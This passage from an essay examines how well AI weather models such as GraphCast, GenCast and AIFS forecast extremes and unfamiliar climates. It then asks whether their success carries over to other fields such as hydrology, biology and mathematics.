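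*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) may help to explain this. It reports that, of nine AI weather models run for a year each, the ones that remained stable tended to remove noise added to their inputs, which gives small disturbances little chance to grow.

If GraphCast lacks the butterfly effect, a month-long GraphCast forecast doesn't show that the atmosphere lacks it too. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another GraphCast run. A model with badly wrong dynamics should not match the weather for four weeks, so small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns less than the theory holds. Their argument assumes that the adjusted starting states are closer to the truth, but those states might instead contain errors that cancel GraphCast's own mistakes.

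Early evidence suggested that cancellation explained part of the improvement. At day four, the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of that gap may come from technical differences, such as Pangu-Weather's finer grid and its use of one starting state instead of two.

Vonich and Hakim have since cast more doubt on their own interpretation. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast separately for each forecast. A correction with about 90,000 parameters, a quarter of a percent of the network's total, also cut the ten-day error by 86%. The improvement alone therefore cannot show whether the original problem was the starting state or the model.

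Vonich and Hakim then allowed changes to the starting state only when these improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The average gain over ten days fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather, so much of the original gain was probably specific to GraphCast. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because some of it may come from overfitting the adjustments to the quirks of each case.

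The new tests went no further than ten days, so they don't refute the longer result. For now, though, that result gives meteorologists little reason to abandon the two-week limit. It gives them a new way to study the question with little compute, and the same researchers could use it to find a weakness in their own claim. A good next test would be to run a physics-based model from the adjusted states, as Vonich and Hakim suggest. A model fine enough to include the butterfly effect takes a great deal of compute, so the networks don't remove the main computing burden of settling this question.

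### Good scores without the right physics

An ensemble forecast can score well while getting small-scale winds wrong. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* summarises a 2026 study, led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, of a year of GenCast forecasts of winds near the height of the jet stream. For large weather systems, GenCast's ensemble spread grew much as it should. At scales below about 400 km, the winds looked like random noise. The smallest motions gained energy as the forecast went on, whereas in physics-based models they lose it.

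Kim and Yoon also split the wind into a rotating part and a part that spreads out or converges. The two parts should differ in strength at certain scales, but in GenCast they became equal, as they would in pure noise. Kim and Yoon found the same flat pattern of small-scale energy in four versions of GenCast and in ECMWF's AIFS ensemble. Both systems use random noise to make their ensemble members, and Kim suspects that some of that noise remains in the forecasts.

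This complicates the finding that members of the AIFS ensemble keep their fine detail out to day ten, because a forecast can have the right amount of detail without that detail being realistic. Unrealistic detail can have little effect on forecast scores, since large weather systems account for most of the wind's energy. It may not matter much to someone who wants to know whether a gale is likely on Thursday, but a scientist studying how energy moves between storms and the jet stream could mistake noise for a real physical process.

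Schmidt's broader criticism is that emulators learn correlations and rely on these persisting, which helps explain their unreliable responses to conditions such as uniformly warmer oceans. In his view they "don't provide any understanding for why things change", so scientists still need to develop physics-based models. Vonich and Hakim's work on the Hadley circulation suggests that this is slightly too strong, since researchers can use a network to find clues about the atmosphere. But they still need other evidence to check that a clue reflects the atmosphere and isn't a quirk of the network.

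One reply is that prediction is a central aim of meteorology, so better forecasts are an advance in the field. Shenolikar, Ruti and Chung (2025), in *The AI revolution in weather forecasting is here*, point out that forecasts protect lives and property and guide decisions in farming, energy and construction. An extra half-day of warning is valuable whether or not anyone can explain how the neural network produced it.

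The reply is good, but it only supports the claim that forecasts have improved. With physics-based models, better forecasts and better understanding often went together, because modellers could trace a bad forecast to a poorly represented process, such as cloud formation, and learn something by fixing it. Machine learning weakens that link because a network can now extend useful forecasts by a day without giving meteorologists a better account of the weather. Forecast scores have therefore become a poorer guide to how much meteorologists understand.

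## Whether the weather result carries over to other fields

Success in weather forecasting is evidence about science as a whole only if other fields share the conditions that made the weather models possible. Few fields have all the advantages that weather forecasting had.

The best-known advantage of weather forecasting is its data, since ERA5 gave developers decades of global weather without gaps. Meteorologists had also long agreed on how to score a forecast. Researchers at Google and ECMWF built those scores into WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark that provides past weather and other models' forecasts for comparison. *The work of thought* (Oldham-Dorrington, Quinting and Sobolowski, 2025) argues that open access to ERA5 and the first WeatherBench was essential because it let computer scientists who knew little about the atmosphere build models that met forecasters' needs.

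The computer scientists working on weather forecasting had a strong baseline to beat, since ECMWF had spent decades improving its physics-based model. New weather also arrives every day, so anyone can score a ten-day forecast ten days later, against an outcome that cannot have leaked into the training data. Weather services were also ready to use models that worked, as ECMWF did with AIFS.

| Field | Past cases to learn from | Test of a new prediction | Results with AI |
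|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Decades of hourly global data | The actual weather, within days | Beats the best physics-based models on most scores |
| River flow | Shared records for hundreds of river basins | Gauge readings, within days | Consistently beats physics-based models |
| Protein structure | A public archive of structures found by experiment | Unpublished structures, in blind competitions | Close to experimental accuracy for many proteins |
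| Climate projection | Recent decades, plus simulations | Decades of waiting, or comparison with other models | Good on the recent climate, unreliable on much warmer ones |
| Agriculture | Few shared datasets | Field measurements, often after a whole season | Promising studies that are hard to compare |
| Mathematics | Published proofs and problems | A proof-checking program | Proofs of major open conjectures |

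River flow prediction is the best evidence in the table that the weather result can carry over. Stanford HAI describes CAMELS, a shared dataset on the terrain, climate, soil and streamflow of 671 river basins in the United States. Neural networks trained on hundreds of these basins together have consistently beaten models that simulate how water moves through each one. CAMELS is far smaller than ERA5, so a field may not need as much data as ERA5 provides. The main result dates from 2019, before GraphCast, which suggests that hydrology and weather succeeded for similar reasons rather than by chance. In agriculture, by contrast, shared benchmarks are so scarce that research groups can hardly tell whether they are making progress.

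Protein structure prediction, the most famous success of AI in biology, also had unusually good data. Epoch AI quotes a report by the US National Academies that says life-science data are mostly fragmented, with the notable exceptions of gene sequences and molecular structures. Epoch AI considers it an open question whether researchers can collect data as easily for other biological problems. It cites a 2024 test by the company Leash Bio, in which predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins were little or no better than chance. It also notes that several groups, including Leash Bio, are now collecting biological data in bulk for AI, and that the value of new drugs gives them good reason to continue.

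Weather forecasters never needed some of the kinds of data that other fields lack. Stanford HAI contrasts abundant gene sequences with scarce measurements of how cells respond when researchers change something in them. A forecaster can learn from watching the weather, but a drug researcher needs to know what an intervention will do, which usually means carrying it out. Simulation can sometimes help. Chemists now have OMol25, a dataset of more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations on molecules, but there is no comparably reliable simulator of a living cell.

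### Whether the networks need a physics-based model

Most machine-learning weather models depend on a physics-based model for both their training data and the estimate of current conditions from which they forecast. A field without a mature simulator would have neither. Two newer systems weaken this objection to generalizing from weather, because they forecast directly from observations.

Aardvark Weather (Allen and colleagues, 2025) needs no analysis to make a forecast, but its developers used ERA5 to train it. It therefore learned what a complete atmosphere looks like from a reconstruction that is partly based on physics.

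*From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) describes AI-DOP, an experimental version of AIFS trained only on gridded observations. It uses no reanalysis in training and doesn't start its forecasts from an analysis. Instead, it steps through the latest 30 hours of satellite, balloon, aircraft and surface measurements in six-hour windows, then forecasts what the instruments will measure next. ECMWF runs two versions every day, on grids of about 100 km and 30 km, and can produce forecasts within minutes of the latest observations.

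AI-DOP is a prototype that uses a limited subset of the available observations. ECMWF describes its forecasts of past cases as skilful, a weaker claim than it makes for AIFS. If later versions match AIFS, the physics-based model will have been a convenient but unnecessary source of training data. Other fields would still need an equivalent of the observations. AI-DOP gets its data through the same system that collects and prepares them for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and that system relies on a worldwide network of instruments that governments have paid for over decades.

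### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Even ERA5 has little data at the extremes, so they can be used to test how a weather network performs without a close precedent. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each land grid cell and calendar month, then looked for later values beyond those limits. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are not independent, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

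Over all of 2020, GraphCast and the Chinese model Fuxi had lower temperature errors than ECMWF's HRES at most lead times, and all three networks tested, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather, had lower wind errors. But HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and the results for 2018 were the same. The networks forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in each place's training data. HRES did better on records even though the networks started from ERA5 data, which drew on observations up to nine hours after the start of the forecast, compared with three hours for HRES.

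One objection is that testing only on days that turned out to be extreme favours any model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also examined cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's operational data had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and found that HRES still did better.

Smoothing could also explain part of the result, since it weakens extremes even when the training data include many similar cases. But smoothing increases with lead time, and the networks trailed HRES most at short lead times. This suggests that the networks do have trouble going beyond their training data.

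The networks in the test are also old. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the study, as saying that newer ensemble models may capture extremes better. Zhang and colleagues expect ensemble models to have similar trouble because they learn from the same ERA5 data, but they did not test any.

### What networks can learn from other oceans

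The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes how Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a network on decades of weather data after removing every hurricane stronger than Category 2. They then gave it atmospheric conditions that lead to a Category 5 hurricane within a few days. The network forecast a storm each time, but never one stronger than Category 2.

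A network trained without Atlantic hurricanes but with Pacific ones could still forecast strong hurricanes in the Atlantic. It had learned something about hurricanes that held in both oceans. A real forecast offers similar evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines that case and uses "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record.

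These results show that a network can make up for a short local record if its training data include the same process from somewhere else. This may also be why river-flow models improve when they are trained on hundreds of basins together. But the data must include the process at full strength in at least one place.

Newer models do better on cyclones, though not in every respect. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with GenCast and with FGN, the network behind Google's WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. The paper scored each ensemble by the probability it gave to the storm's actual location. FGN beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms and GenCast on 78%. The comparison left out 12 other storms because, in at least one model, too few ensemble members produced a matching storm.

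Both networks still underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analysis on average. The networks' winds resembled those in ERA5, which also underestimates cyclones, even though Google had trained both networks further on ECMWF's operational data. The error may therefore come partly from the training data. Chalumeau and colleagues selected storms for reaching at least hurricane strength, not for exceeding every storm in the training data, so their results don't overturn those on record-breaking events.

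In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) show how much a model can gain from better data. They trained Google's WeatherNext Cyclones on about 20 terabytes of gridded weather and about 10 megabytes of records on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The cyclone records contained the true peak winds, which a 28 km grid smooths away. The model starts from ECMWF's analysis and predicts the gridded weather together with each cyclone's position, strength and size.

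For storms from 2023 to 2025, the model gave a day or more of extra lead time over leading operational models for both track and intensity. Its average position error five days ahead was 230 km in 2023 and 2024, against 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Forecasting winds that are too weak is therefore not a fixed limit of neural networks. For other fields, this suggests that a small, carefully maintained set of measurements can be very useful when a much larger dataset covers the surrounding conditions, but most fields with little data also lack that larger dataset.

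### A world with warmer oceans

Climate projection requires more than predicting a new record in one place, because the whole atmosphere moves outside the range of past data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from six groups, all trained on ERA5. Each had to simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 given the observed sea-surface temperatures. Most reproduced the average climate with smaller errors than a conventional physics-based model, although that model, unlike them, had not been fitted to ERA5.

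The groups then repeated the simulations with every ocean 2 °C and 4 °C warmer. In the physics-based model, the air warmed about as much as the sea, and the land warmed more. Google's NeuralGCM and a model called DLESyM came fairly close to this. Two others warmed but missed the extra warming on land. Three warmed too little over the ocean and cooled the land, which is physically implausible. Good scores on the recent climate had given little warning of this. (The eighth entry was a second version of NeuralGCM.)

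A weather model can give sensible answers without including equations for the movement of air. NeuralGCM combines such equations with a neural network, but DLESyM works without them.

The test was harsh in some ways. The organisers withheld carbon dioxide levels from the models because CO2 rises so steadily that a network can use it to work out the date and memorise when events happened. Some of the models also received fixed placeholder values for sea temperature over land, which did not rise with the ocean, though Henn and colleagues found that this did not fully account for the differences. Nobody has observed a world with uniformly warmer oceans, so the results can only be compared with those of another model. A separate test, *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (2025), had similarly mixed results. The networks reproduced the rainfall response, but some got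 land warming and the radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere wrong.

Supplying CO2 levels doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports that earlier versions of ACE, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, received CO2 levels and still behaved unphysically when the ocean was 4 °C warmer or CO2 suddenly quadrupled. The paper attributes this to their training. Schmidt gives an example of how training can cause such errors. In ERA5, each day usually resembles the one before, so a network learns to predict little change and may not simulate warming when the ocean suddenly warms.

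Better training can help emulators handle unfamiliar climates. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) describes hiding some inputs during training, which improved results on such climates when combined with removing global averages. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes an emulator trained on physics-based simulations with several levels of CO2. It accurately reproduced the patterns of warming and rainfall at levels not included in its training. Schmidt reports a more radical idea from a recent workshop, which is to train on simulations with near-random changes in ocean temperature so that the network can separate causes from coincidences.

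Training on simulated data makes an emulator depend more on physics-based models than training on ERA5 does. In ERA5, observations repeatedly correct the physics-based model, but there are no observations of 2060 to correct a simulation of that year. An emulator trained on such simulations will inherit any errors they contain.

### Weak baselines and crowded topics

Published successes in other fields can also be less like the weather result than they appear. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluids and related systems. (This is not the Hakim of the GraphCast predictability study.) Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline for the comparison.

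A common mistake is to compare a fast, approximate network with a slow, precise solver. Suppose a network runs 100 times as fast as a solver, but a coarser run of the same solver would match the network's accuracy and be 50 times as fast as the original run. At equal accuracy, the network is then only twice as fast.

The accuracy comparisons with ECMWF largely avoid this problem, because weather services relied on HRES and ENS and ECMWF had every reason to make them as good as it could. The claims about computing and energy use need more care. On AIFS's 31 km grid, a physics-based model would have about a twelfth as many points as on the IFS's 9 km grid and could take time steps about 3.4 times as long, so it would need roughly a fortieth of the computing. Part of AIFS's thousandfold energy saving therefore comes from its coarser grid. But AIFS still beats the 9 km model on most scores, which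 a 31 km physics-based model would be unlikely to do.

A second criticism is that AI may draw researchers towards fields that already resemble weather forecasting. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research using AI covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower, and it clustered where data were plentiful. If AI is drawing researchers towards such fields, a growing list of AI successes could partly reflect which fields they chose to study.

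The study compares people who chose to use AI with people who did not, so it cannot show that AI caused all of the difference. It may also be sensible for researchers to start where the tools work best. Fields that lack data can sometimes get it, as happened when public institutions decided to build ERA5 and CAMELS. Even so, the criticism means that counting successes is a poor way to judge how AI will do in fields that do not yet have such datasets.

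### Mathematics and cheap checking

Mathematics shows that AI can advance a field that lacks most of the conditions that helped it in weather forecasting. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. The models found the proof on 18 October 2026, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

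People who forecast AI progress had not expected this. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that AI had shown little improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. Stanford HAI's 2026 report still placed major open problems well beyond AI's reach.

Mathematics has an easy and almost perfect test for proposed proofs. A model can make thousands of attempts at a problem, and a proof checker can reject the wrong ones without waiting for an experiment or a mathematician's judgement. The successful attempts can then become new training data. The models also learned from a great deal of mathematical writing, but mathematics has no equivalent of ERA5, a uniform record of similar cases from which to predict the next one. Weather forecasts are also easy to check, but new weather to check them against arrives only one day at a time. The translation of climate models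 by agents is closer to mathematics in this respect.

Being able to check results quickly and easily may therefore matter more than having a large record of past cases, at least for general-purpose models. That widens the range of fields where AI could speed up research, though the evidence for this doesn't come from weather forecasting. The wider range still excludes much of experimental science. A new drug typically takes about eight years to get through trials and approval, according to Epoch AI, and a proof checker cannot shorten that. Even in mathematics, the checker only confirms that a proof is correct, so mathematicians still have to decide which theorems are worth proving.
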